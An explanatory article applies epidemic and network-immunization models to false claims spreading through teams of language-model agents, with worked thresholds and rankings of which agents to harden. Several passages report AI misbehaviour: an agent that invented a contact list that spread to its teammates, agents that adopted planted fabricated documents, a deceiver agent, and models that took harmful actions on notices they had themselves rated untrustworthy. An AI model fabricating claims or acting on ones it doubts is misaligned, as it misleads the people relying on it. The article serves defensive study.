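# Epidemic Models and Network Immunization for Protecting Networks of Language-Model Agents from False Claims

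## False claims, agent networks and the language of epidemics

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model reads text, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools such as a web search or a payment system. Companies and researchers now often run several agents as a team that exchanges messages, reports and files, so one agent can build on another's mistake. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for about a century, studying how diseases spread through contact and whom to vaccinate when vaccine is scarce. Researchers increasingly use their models to study how far a false claim will spread among agents and which agents to protect first.

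Suppose a company uses five agents to plan its entry into the heat-pump market of a small country. The search agent finds a web page that puts yearly sales at 400,000 units, when the real number is 40,000. It reports the figure to a coordinating agent, which passes it to the other three. The forecasting agent quotes it in its report. The staffing agent never mentions it, but asks for ten times as many installers as the market could employ. The budgeting agent replies that 400,000 looks wrong and that the national statistics give 40,000. The coordinator now has two reports that fit the figure and one that does not, and it keeps the figure.

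Parts of this scenario have happened. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes how both assistants repeated the contents of a journalist's made-up blog page to users as fact. A false claim has also spread within a team of agents, though an agent made that one up. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the people who run AI Village, a project in which agents running models from several companies work together on open-ended goals. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list for an event. The false claim reached every agent and wasted more than eight hours of the group's time.

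In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven set-ups of research agents on 100 tasks. These agents search the web at length and write a report. For each task, the researchers wrote credible-looking documents supporting one false conclusion and added them to the material the agents could retrieve. Without such a document, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one document added, 54.7% of reports endorsed it on average, and further documents raised that share only slightly.

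### Agents, channels and hubs

An agent network is a set of language-model agents and the channels through which one can send text to another. In graph terms, the agents are nodes and the channels are edges. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build the graph from a system's logs, drawing an edge from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the second's context, the text from which a model writes its next message. This rule includes channels that nobody designed as channels. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tracks fabricated claims through direct messages, through articles that one agent publishes and another later finds by searching, and through the private memory where an agent stores a claim for later use.

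An agent's degree is the number of channels it has. Because edges have a direction, *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey of mathematical models of how opinions spread, separates in-degree from out-degree. For agents, in-degree is the number of others an agent reads from, and out-degree is the number it writes to. An agent that reads one news feed and writes a daily digest for two hundred subscribers has an in-degree of 1 and an out-degree of 200, so it has few chances to pick up a false claim and many to pass one on. Where every channel runs both ways, the two numbers are equal and "degree" can refer to either.

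A hub is an agent whose degree is far above the network's average. In the heat-pump team, the coordinator has degree 4 and each specialist has degree 1, so the average is 1.6. With fifty specialists instead of four, the coordinator would have degree 50 and the average would still be just under 2.

### What "infected" has to mean

Epidemic models sort a population into states. A susceptible agent has not taken up the false claim and has no correction at hand that would stop it from doing so. An infected agent, or carrier, asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true. A recovered agent has gone back to rejecting the claim and no longer spreads it. A susceptible agent becomes a carrier in two steps. The first is exposure, when the claim arrives in the agent's context, and the second is adoption, when the agent becomes a carrier. The transmission probability, T, is the chance that a carrier,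 before it stops spreading the claim, turns a given susceptible neighbour into a carrier, so it covers both steps.

For many diseases, a laboratory test can establish who is infected. There is no agreed test for what a language model holds to be true, and asking the model is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, had them rate each notice's credibility, and then gave them a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools to do so. The models carried out the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Some of that gap is probably obedience to the user, since models acted less often when the researchers removed the direct request. Asking for a rating also affected what the models did, and harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average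 without it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar split between judgment and action in research agents. Five models with search access had classed every planted document as misleading when that was their only task, and three of those models then ran the open-source research agents.

The definition therefore has to rest on what agents write and do. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) track one externally checkable false claim at a time and use the message record to assign each agent one of four states: the claim is absent; the agent has received it but done nothing with it; the agent asserts, uses or retransmits it as true; or the agent explicitly rejects it while the correcting evidence is still available.

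It is difficult to define when an agent "uses" a claim. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold with the claim removed from its context. Under this definition, the staffing agent is a carrier, although a text search for "400,000" would miss it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, likewise counts decisions that rest on an unchallenged false premise, such as spending based on a false report that a client has approved a larger budget.

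The budgeting agent presents the opposite difficulty, because its message contains the false figure but it is not a carrier, although a careless reading of the logs would count it as one. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together and an automatic judge marked agents down for reporting a teammate's mistake. A judge like that would count the budgeting agent, the only one that stopped the claim, as infected, and would overstate how far the claim had spread.

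Reading agents' states from logs has its own drawbacks. A person or another model must judge whether a conclusion depends on an unstated premise. The logs must also go back far enough to include the origin of an error. In the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces, a median of five recorded hops separated that origin from the first visible symptom. An agent that would repeat the claim if asked, but is never asked, counts only as exposed.

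### The basic model and the herd immunity threshold

The standard model has three states and takes its name from them: susceptible, infected, recovered, or SIR. Shirzadi and colleagues trace this line of work to 1927. In words, carriers meet susceptible agents and convert some of them; carriers stop spreading the claim at a steady rate; an agent that has stopped never starts again. Let s, i and c be the shares of agents that are susceptible, carriers and corrected. (Epidemiologists write R for the last share, but R is also the symbol for the reproduction number.) Then:

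ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dc/dt = γ i

Here β is the rate at which one carrier would convert others if all of them were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which carriers stop being carriers. If γ is 0.2 per round of messages, an agent stays a carrier for five rounds on average. If β is 0.6 per round, a carrier at the start of the spread converts an average of 0.6 agents per round, or three in total.

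That product is the reproduction number, R = β/γ, the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces early in an outbreak. R can also be calculated from the transmission probability, T. If the first carrier writes to ten susceptible neighbours and T = 0.3, it produces three new carriers on average.

The threshold follows from the second equation. The share of carriers grows only while β s is larger than γ, which is the same as s > 1/R. Suppose that before the claim arrives a share v of the agents is already immune. The susceptible share is then 1 − v, and the claim cannot take off if 1 − v < 1/R, so that

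v > 1 − 1/R.

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. For R = 3 it is two thirds. A carrier that would have converted three agents converts only one when two of every three are immune. That one replaces the carrier, and any further immunity makes the outbreak shrink. The threshold is one third for R = 1.5 and four fifths for R = 5.

The model also predicts that a claim that takes off in an unprotected population eventually reaches about 94% of agents for R = 3 and about 58% for R = 1.5. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026), which fits SIR to false claims on social media, objects that the model predicts near-universal exposure whenever R is above 1, while real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. The objection is too broad as worded, since 58% is not near-universal, but it is fair for larger values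 of R.

A more basic weakness is the assumption of perfect mixing, which means that every agent is equally likely to pass the claim to every other. Shirzadi and colleagues call this quite unrealistic for real networks, and on a network with hubs the formula 1 − 1/R can give a badly wrong estimate of how many agents need protection.

### Hardening agents, and what it costs

Hardening is any measure that lowers an agent's chance of adopting a false claim. The simplest is a warning in the agent's instructions. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) used a single sentence telling agents that the extra information they were given might be unreliable. Training on labelled falsehoods changes the model itself. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) mix false claims, each marked as false and paired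 with its correction, into the data for a model's further training, at 5% to 10% of the text. With source weighting, as in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), an agent trusts its peers according to their past reliability, but it may keep trusting a good peer too long after that peer becomes unreliable. A duty to verify requires the agent to treat a claim as unproven until a primary source or independent evidence supports it. Zhu and colleagues tried this instruction, and it reduced the adoption of false conclusions but did not end it.

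None of these measures gives full immunity. The efficacy of a measure is the fraction by which it lowers the chance of adoption. In the experiment of Kanaan and colleagues, a forewarning cut harmful actions by Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash from 29% to 7%, an efficacy of about 0.76. It cut them from 75% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an efficacy of 0.29, and had almost no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. These rates describe compliance with a notice, not belief in a colleague's message, so they can only illustrate the arithmetic. With efficacy e, hardening a share v of the agents lowers the reproduction number from R to R(1 − e v), and the share needed to stop the spread rises from 1 − 1/R to (1 − 1/R)/e. At R = 3, an efficacy of 0.76 means hardening 88% of the agents instead of 67%. At an efficacy of 0.29, the claim still spreads even if every agent is hardened, because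 R falls only to about 2.1.

Hardening every agent as strongly as possible would take money and time. A warning sentence adds almost nothing to either, but the second defence of Zhu and colleagues adds a whole round of work, in which a further agent rechecks a finished report claim by claim with its own searches. The larger problem is that hardened agents also reject true claims. The forewarning that protected Gemini-3.6-Flash cut its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. The tradeoff was much better for Gemma-2-27B, another Google model, where harmful actions fell by 20 points and legitimate ones by only 7.

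Becker and colleagues found no such drawback. Their agents answered test questions in teams of three, and some or all of the agents were given a false passage to read. When all three had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 0.18 under majority voting. When the passage was true or absent, the warning made no significant difference. The results probably disagree because the tasks differ. An agent that doubts a passage about a general-knowledge question can still use what the model already knows, but an agent that doubts a notice about a moved appointment has no other information to use.

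Agent teams mostly resemble the appointment case, because work is divided so that each agent learns things the others do not. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gives each agent a piece of the evidence. Honest agents could put the pieces together by talking, but one deceiver with a key piece badly damaged the result, and honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. The useful facts and the false ones traveled through the same channels. But peer information may be less valuable than this suggests. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers who agree with each other are more effective at talking models out of right answers than right peers are at talking them out of wrong ones. It recommends treating a peer's answer as a claim to check rather than a vote.

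If hardening has drawbacks and only some agents can be hardened, it matters which ones are chosen. Epidemiology's answer is targeted immunization, which selects agents by their position in the network instead of at random. Position seems to matter even in very small groups. In the three-agent debates of Becker and colleagues, agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

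It is also unclear how far the comparison with disease holds. A virus changes little within an outbreak, but a claim can change each time an agent restates it, and an agent that has accepted a correction can later lose it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents running on the same underlying model tend to share its blind spots, which makes them worse at catching each other's errors. The basic epidemic model instead assumes that each exposed agent has an independent chance of resisting a claim.

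## Epidemic theory: thresholds on networks and whom to immunize

Assuming perfect mixing on a network with hubs usually makes the estimate of R much too low, so a claim looks easier to stop than it is.

### How hubs raise R

The average degree gives a first estimate of how many agents a newly converted agent can convert in turn, but it needs two corrections. First, the new carrier received the claim through one of its own channels, and the agent at the other end already has it, so a carrier of degree k has only k − 1 channels left to use. The second correction is larger. New carriers tend to be well connected, because an agent with 40 channels has ten times as many ways to receive a claim as an agent with 4.

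If p(k) is the share of agents with degree k, the chance that a channel leads to an agent of degree k is proportional to k × p(k). Averaging k − 1 with those weights gives the number of further contacts of a carrier reached along a channel, and multiplying by the transmission probability gives R:

R = T × (mean squared degree − mean degree) / mean degree

Newman derived this threshold for the SIR model in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*. A disease can become an epidemic if R is above 1, which requires T to exceed mean degree / (mean squared degree − mean degree). If every agent has the same degree k, R is T(k − 1). If degrees are uneven, squaring gives the largest ones a lot of weight.

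Newman checked the result by simulating outbreaks on random networks of 100,000 nodes with uneven degrees. In one case, the formula gave a critical T of 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. A perfectly mixed model with the same average number of transmissions per carrier gave 0.558, so it would wrongly predict that a disease with T = 0.45 dies out.

### A worked example with 1,000 agents

In a network of 1,000 agents where 950 have degree 4 and 50 have degree 40, the mean degree is (950 × 4 + 50 × 40)/1,000 = 5.8. If T is 0.2, a calculation that ignores the hubs gives R = 5.8 × 0.2 = 1.16, which implies that 1 − 1/1.16, or about 14% of the agents, must be immune.

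The squared degrees add up to 950 × 16 + 50 × 1,600 = 95,200, so their mean is 95.2. A carrier reached along a channel therefore has (95.2 − 5.8)/5.8 = 15.4 further contacts on average. That makes R = 3.08, so if we choose agents at random, we must immunize 1 − 1/3.08, or 68%, of them. Immunizing a random 14% would only reduce R to about 2.7. The figure of 1.16 applies to the first step of an outbreak that starts with a randomly chosen agent. From the second step on, the carriers are disproportionately hubs.

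To see what targeting can do, split the sum by type of agent. Each agent contributes k(k − 1) to it, which is 12 for an ordinary agent and 1,560 for a hub. All the ordinary agents together contribute 11,400 and the hubs 78,000, so 5% of the agents account for 87% of R. Immunizing an agent removes its contribution:

R = 0.2 × (sum of k(k − 1) over agents still susceptible) / 5,800

Immunizing 38 hubs leaves R at 1.04. Immunizing 39 lowers it to 0.985, below the threshold of 1, so the claim can no longer spread widely. Those 39 hubs are 3.9% of the agents, whereas random immunization would have to cover 68% to bring R below 1. Immunizing 39 random agents would leave R at 2.96.

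A claim with a high R can still miss most of the agents. Newman's equations also give the size of an outbreak, and for this network, with nobody immune, they predict that the claim reaches about 39% of the agents, including almost all the hubs but only 36% of the ordinary agents. The basic model with R = 3.08 would predict about 95%. Most ordinary agents escape because they have only four channels through which the claim could reach them.

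In Newman's theory, 39% is also the chance that a claim starting with a random agent takes off, so most false claims would die out after a few conversations even with no defence. The figure is less reliable as a chance of take-off, because *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that Newman's method gives the right threshold and final size but the wrong chance of take-off when carriers differ in how long they stay infectious.

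### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the connections as random apart from the degrees, but many agent teams have a deliberate layout. For the coordinator with fifty specialists, the mean degree is 1.96 and the mean squared degree is 50, so the formula gives 24.5 further contacts and a critical T of only 0.04. But a claim that starts with one specialist can reach only the coordinator and then the other 49 specialists. At T = 0.2, well above that threshold, about three agents end up carrying the claim on average, counting the first.

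Newman's derivation also assumes that the network has few short loops. If two carriers both write to a third agent, they can convert it only once, but the formula counts it twice. The 1,000-agent example fits this assumption poorly. Hubs have 2,000 of the 5,800 channel ends, so a typical hub has about 14 other hubs among its 40 neighbours, and the 50 hubs form a dense cluster. The value R = 3.08 therefore describes only the first few steps, and the figures of 68% and 39 hubs are probably slight overestimates.

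The transmission probability T can vary from one pair of agents to another without changing the threshold, as long as it varies independently of everything else, because only the average matters. The threshold does change if T depends on degree. Newman finds that no epidemic is possible, whatever the degrees are, when a carrier's T is inversely proportional to its degree. A hub that can send only a fixed number of messages would come close to that case. When channels are one-way, as is common among agents, the formula needs both in-degree and out-degree.

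### Hardening that only partly works

The calculations so far assume that immune agents are fully immune. Newman's equations also cover agents whose chance of catching the disease depends on their degree, so they apply when hubs are imperfectly hardened. With efficacy e, a hardened hub contributes (1 − e) × 1,560 to the sum instead of 0. The table gives R for the 1,000-agent network under several choices.

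| Agents hardened | Efficacy | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.08 |
| 39 at random | 1 | 2.96 |
| 39 hubs | 1 | 0.985 |
| All 50 hubs | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| All 50 hubs | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| All 1,000 agents | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| All 1,000 agents | 0.5 | 1.54 |

At an efficacy of 0.5, hardening every agent lowers R only to 1.54, compared with 1.74 for hardening just the hubs, though it covers twenty times as many agents, and the claim still spreads. Randomly hardening a fraction v of agents multiplies R by 1 − e v, as in the basic model, so even hardening every agent brings R below 1 only if the efficacy e is above 0.68. At lower efficacies, no way of selecting agents can stop the spread, because even hardening all of them is not enough. Hardening only the hubs requires an efficacy of about 0.77 to bring R below 1.

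So targeting greatly reduces the number of agents to harden, but it barely lowers how effective the hardening must be. The saving also shrinks quickly once efficacy falls below about 0.8. At full immunity, targeting requires hardening 39 hubs, against 676 agents chosen at random, and at an efficacy of 0.8 it requires 49 hubs against 845 random agents. At 0.76, the figure for one model's response to a forewarning, hardening every hub leaves R at 1.04, so another 123 ordinary agents must be hardened, for a total of 173 against 889. At 0.7, the total is 741 against 966, and targeting has lost most of its advantage.

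Partial hardening also protects a hub less once a claim is common. A hub hardened with efficacy 0.8 has a 4% chance of adopting the claim from any one carrier. Its chance of adopting the claim rises to 34% if ten of its neighbours are carriers, and to 56% if twenty are. These figures assume that each message is an independent trial. A hub whose warning reliably stops a certain kind of claim would resist it however many neighbours repeated it.

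### Very large networks and the vanishing threshold

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to 1/k^α for some exponent α. With α = 2.5, nodes of degree 200 are 5.7 times rarer than nodes of degree 100. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), many real networks have exponents between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, its mean degree settles at a fixed value, but its mean squared degree keeps rising because larger networks contain larger hubs. For any T above zero, R therefore rises too, and the threshold tends to zero.

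Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reached this result in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* while trying to explain why computer viruses survived for so long but infected only a tiny share of computers. They analysed 814 viruses reported between February 1996 and March 2000. Strains survived for 6 to 14 months on average, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. A model with an ordinary threshold could produce this pattern only if every virus happened to have a spreading rate just above the threshold.

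The two physicists instead simulated viruses on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, using the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), in which recovered nodes can be infected again. They found no threshold, meaning that infections persisted at every spreading rate β/γ, where β is now the rate at which a carrier converts one given neighbour. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani later proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that the result holds whether or not hubs tend to link to other hubs.

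The lack of a threshold is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, an infection that spreads slowly persists in only a few nodes. In a network with exponent 3 and a minimum degree of 3, the approximate formula of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani gives an infected share of about 7% when the spreading rate is 0.1, and 0.25% when it is 0.05. Second, real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold. For the same type of network, it is about 2/(3 ln N), where N is the number of nodes, which gives 0.097 for a thousand nodes and 0.048 for a million. An estimate based only on the mean degree would be 0.167.

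A claim can therefore invade a thousand-agent network of this shape more easily than the network's average degree suggests, but a weak enough claim will still die out. When the exponent is above 3, the mean squared degree stays finite and the SIR threshold returns. However, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that the SIS model behaves as it does on an even network only when the exponent is above 4.

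As the epidemic threshold vanishes, random immunization must cover nearly every node, because the required share, 1 − 1/R, tends to 1. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated random and targeted immunization at a spreading rate of 0.25. On a network where all nodes had similar degrees, immunizing about 38.5% of them ended the infection, and choosing the best-connected nodes first made no difference. On a scale-free network, no random share short of the whole network was enough, but immunizing the 16% of nodes with the highest degrees worked. Their approximate formula gives only 7% for that case, so the theory is more reliable for ranking strategies than for estimating how many nodes to immunize.

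They also tested a 6,313-node map of part of the Internet. Immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half, while targeted immunization eliminated the infection with very few immune nodes. The advantage of targeting thus depends on how uneven the degrees are, and whether agent networks in use have hubs has to be determined by observation.

### The largest eigenvalue

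The formula for R needs only a list of degrees because it assumes the wiring is random. That assumption is unnecessary if we know which agent writes to which. The network can then be written as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per agent, with a 1 where a channel joins two agents and a 0 elsewhere. If every agent starts with the number 1, and each agent's number is repeatedly replaced with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the total eventually grows by a steady average factor per round. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and it measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer.

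A claim can spread if it reaches new agents faster than carriers lose it, which happens when its spreading rate β/γ exceeds 1/λ₁. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines this threshold as the value below which an infection dies out exponentially and above which it persists and can break out across the network. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) shows that λ₁ cannot exceed the largest degree in the network. If no agent has more than ten channels, then no claim with a spreading rate below 0.1 can sustain itself, however the agents are wired. An operator who caps every agent's degree therefore knows a spreading rate below which claims die out, without having to compute λ₁.

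For the 1,000-agent network, λ₁ is about 16.4, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, so the threshold for β/γ is about 0.061. The earlier figure of 15.4 further contacts is exactly 1 lower because it excludes routes that go straight back to the agent they came from, which the matrix counts.

Researchers disagree about how well the eigenvalue λ₁ predicts the epidemic threshold. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to a very general epidemic model, meant to cover every model in the published literature, and concludes that λ₁ alone captures the effect of any undirected network. The 2014 review accepts 1/λ₁ as a proven lower bound on the threshold in the SIS model but calls it qualitatively wrong for SIR. On networks with a degree exponent above 3, 1/λ₁ predicts that the SIR threshold vanishes, which exact results and simulations rule out.

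The difference comes from whether agents that drop a claim can take it up again. A network with one centre, k neighbours and no other channels has λ₁ = √k, so a coordinator with 100 specialists has λ₁ = 10. If agents can take the claim up again, the coordinator and specialists can keep reconverting each other, and the claim can circulate for a long time once β/γ is well above 0.1. If corrected agents stay corrected, the claim passes through once and dies out.

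For agent networks, the choice between the two models depends on whether agents relapse after a correction. Until someone has measured that, 1/λ₁ is the safer threshold, because a claim whose spreading rate is below it dies out under both models.

### Whom to harden first

Highest degree is only one way to choose. The main alternatives use different information about the network, and some need much less of it.

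| Strategy | Agents it picks | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | Those with the most channels | Every agent's degree |
| Acquaintance | Random neighbours of random agents | One neighbour of each agent asked |
| k-core position | Those in the most densely connected part | The whole network, though gaps do little harm |
| Bridges | Those on the most shortest paths between others | The whole network, plus much computation |
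| Optimal percolation | The smallest set whose removal breaks up the network | The channels for several steps around each agent |

An operator who runs all the agents can count each agent's channels (its degree) from the message logs. When the agents belong to different organisations, possibly no one has all the logs. For this case, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunization in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. In this method, randomly chosen nodes each name a random neighbour, and that neighbour is immunized. Hubs have many neighbours who might name them, so the procedure finds them without anyone counting channels.

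In the 1,000-agent network, their equations require asking roughly 212 agents, which leads to about 166 immunizations, about 38 of them on hubs. That is 17% of the network, four times as many as direct targeting needs but a quarter of what random selection needs. In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues estimate that their method requires immunizing about 25% of nodes, while random immunization requires nearly all of them. Immunizing only nodes that at least two others have named lowers the figure further. They argue that the method is also harder to cheat because nodes report on their neighbours and not on themselves. Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues developed another method that uses only local information in *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), and found it practically as efficient as full targeting on real social networks.

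The neighbours that randomly chosen agents name are also useful for monitoring. According to the 2014 review, outbreaks reach such well-connected nodes early, so watching them gives advance warning.

Degree can be a misleading measure of a node's influence on spreading when a hub sits at the edge of the network. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010), Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues measured position with the k-shell decomposition. The procedure removes all nodes with one connection, then any left with only one as a result, until no such nodes remain. It then does the same for two connections, three, and so on. The last nodes removed form the core.

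In simulated outbreaks from single nodes in four real networks, including 3.4 million LiveJournal bloggers and the contacts between hospital patients in Sweden, how far an outbreak spread depended mainly on how deep in the core it started. Many hubs at the periphery were poor spreaders. Records of how information travelled on LiveJournal partly support this. Pei and Makse (2013), in *Spreading dynamics in complex networks*, found that degree better identified users who took part in spreading, while depth in the core (k-shell position) better identified those with a large influence.

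But the best starting point for an outbreak is not necessarily the best agent to immunize. Kitsak and colleagues found that when an outbreak starts from several nodes at once, it spreads further from high-degree nodes than from core nodes, because core nodes cluster together and reach the same people. According to the 2014 review, removing one core node by immunizing it has a limited effect, because the other core nodes have many routes around it.

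Conversely, an agent with few connections can be important to immunize if it bridges two groups. Imagine two teams of twenty agents that communicate only through a liaison agent with two channels. The liaison has the lowest degree of all, yet hardening it completely would keep any claim inside the team where it started. Betweenness, the standard measure of such positions, counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node. The 2014 review ranks it among the most effective guides for immunization, especially if recalculated after each removal. Kitsak and colleagues had found that it poorly predicts how far an outbreak travels from its source. The two findings are compatible because a node can be a weak source of outbreaks and still lie on the path they take between groups.

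All these rankings score agents one at a time, but the value of hardening an agent depends on which others are already hard. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, therefore looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks the network into small pieces. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it in reasonable time for every large network, so they built an approximation. It starts from a modified adjacency matrix that leaves out routes going straight back, and looks for the removals that most reduce its largest eigenvalue. This gives each node a score called collective influence, which is the node's (degree − 1) multiplied by the sum of (degree − 1) over all nodes exactly ℓ steps away. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, updates its neighbours' degrees and repeats.

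With ℓ = 1, an agent with four neighbours of degree 40 scores 3 × 4 × 39 = 468. An agent with ten neighbours of degree 4 scores 9 × 10 × 3 = 270, so the agent with fewer channels is immunized first. Morone and Makse tested their method on a network of Twitter users. Removing as many nodes as their method needed to break up the network completely, but choosing them by degree or other simple rankings, left a connected piece containing 30% to 70% of the network. Those rankings needed about 50% more nodes to break up the network, partly because hubs tended to link to one another, so removing a second hub from the same cluster achieved little. Morone, Min and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation*, made the procedure fast enough for very large networks.

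In *Inverse targeting*, Schneider, Mihaljev and Herrmann (2011) first identified the nodes that contribute least to the largest connected cluster, then immunized nodes in the reverse order. This was up to 14% more efficient than repeatedly immunizing the best-connected remaining node on model networks, and up to 33% more efficient on two real ones, the Internet and a co-authorship network of physicists.

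Gains of this size are useful, but they are small compared with the gain from choosing agents by degree instead of at random, which cut the number of immune agents by a factor of 17 in the 1,000-agent example. Choosing by degree also loses little when the network's connections are close to random. When Kitsak and colleagues randomly rewired a real network while keeping every node's degree, all the hubs ended up in the core, and ranking nodes by degree gave the same information as ranking them by position in the core.

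The advanced methods also have weaknesses. *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (Mao, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rankings by immunizing 5% to 15% of the nodes in simulated SIR outbreaks on thousands of small neighbourhoods cut from five real networks. Betweenness, PageRank and leverage did best, and the k-shell ranking did worst. PageRank scores a node by how often a random walker visits it, and leverage compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees.

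For one of the networks, built from astrophysicists' joint papers, they also report the size of the largest connected piece left after immunizing 10% of the nodes. It averaged 264 nodes with collective influence, 251 with degree and 240 with betweenness. Morone and Makse derived collective influence for networks with few short loops, and co-authorship networks have many, which probably explains why it did worse here. Degree lowered the largest eigenvalue the most but did not make the top three. Infection rates in these simulations were mostly well above the threshold, where the number of nodes that remain connected matters more than the eigenvalue. A ranking that is good at preventing outbreaks may therefore not be the best at limiting those that cannot be prevented.

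Mao and colleagues also repeated the comparison on random networks with the same degrees as the real ones, and got the wrong order of strategies. An operator who knows only the agents' degrees can estimate R and find the hubs, but needs the actual map of who writes to whom, or a close imitation of it, to choose between degree, betweenness and the other rankings.

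## An epidemic model built for language-model agents

An agent that receives a false claim can check it before repeating it. The SIR and SIS models leave out this step. SIR also assumes that correction lasts forever, while SIS assumes that it gives no protection. In July 2026, Niu and colleagues published a model that includes checking and lets corrections wear off, and they used it to derive a threshold for networks of language-model agents.

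### Four states and six rates

The model tracks one checkable false claim as agents move between the four states already described, which Niu and colleagues call susceptible, exposed, infectious (the carriers) and corrected. Six rates govern these moves. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Rate | Symbol | Move | Example, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure through one channel | t | Susceptible to exposed | 0.2 |
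| Adoption | σ | Exposed to carrier | 0.3 |
| Rejection before passing on | r | Exposed to corrected | 0.3 |
| Later correction | γ | Carrier to corrected | 0.25 |
| Checking in advance | u | Susceptible to corrected | 0 |
| Loss of correction | ω | Corrected to susceptible | 0.1 |

Niu and colleagues write rejection as a Greek ν and checking in advance as a Latin v, which look nearly identical in print, so r and u are safer. For a single agent, let s, e, x and c be the probabilities that it is susceptible, exposed, a carrier or corrected. Then:

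ds/dt = −λ s − u s + ω c

de/dt = λ s − (σ + r) e

dx/dt = σ e − γ x

dc/dt = r e + γ x + u s − ω c

Here λ is the agent's total exposure, the sum over every agent it reads from of the channel's exposure rate times the probability that the sender is a carrier. Each agent has its own equations and can have its own rates, so the model can describe a team that includes both careful and careless agents.

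### The invasion factor

Early in an outbreak almost nobody is a carrier, and the equations reduce to a table K with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of times that carrier j, before someone corrects it, turns agent i into a carrier:

K_ij = q_i × t_ij / γ_j, where q_i = ω_i/(u_i + ω_i) × σ_i/(σ_i + r_i)

For all agents at once, this is the matrix K = P T Γ⁻¹, where P is the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities q, Γ is the diagonal matrix of correction rates γ, and T is the matrix of exposure rates (not the transmission probability). The invasion factor R is the spectral radius of K, which is its largest eigenvalue because K has no negative entries. The claim dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. This threshold is exact for the equations, but in a real team of a few dozen agents, a claim with R above 1 can still die out by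 chance.

A defender can change each part of the formula. The ratio t/γ is the number of exposures a carrier causes through one channel before it is corrected. With the example values, a carrier exposes each reader 0.2 times per round for four rounds, or 0.8 times in total. A defender can reduce that number by removing the channel, sending fewer messages through it or correcting the carrier sooner.

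The ratio σ/(σ + r) is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim instead of rejecting it, which is 0.5 in the example. Requiring agents to verify claims raises r, and tripling r to 0.9 halves the ratio to 0.25. Making the agent slower at everything delays the outbreak but changes neither the ratio nor R.

The last part, ω/(u + ω), is the share of time in which the agent has no correction at hand. If the agent checks the subject in advance as often as it loses corrections, it is protected half the time and its susceptibility halves. Relapse affects R only through this part, which always equals 1 for a team that never checks in advance. For such a team, relapse does not affect whether a claim can take off, but it does affect whether the claim can come back. For a team that relies on checking in advance, more frequent relapse can raise R substantially. If ω rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while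 u stays at 0.1, the agent is unprotected 75% of the time instead of 50%. Later experiments have measured how often models relapse.

With the example values, each entry of K for a connected pair is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is an expected count, not a probability, because some of the 0.8 exposures reach an agent that has already received the claim and cannot be converted twice. If a carrier's spell ends at a random time, as the model assumes, the carrier has a 44% chance (0.8/1.8) of exposing a given reader at least once, so the transmission probability is 22%. R therefore overstates the danger when channels are busy, but the difference is small when the expected number of exposures is near 0.1.

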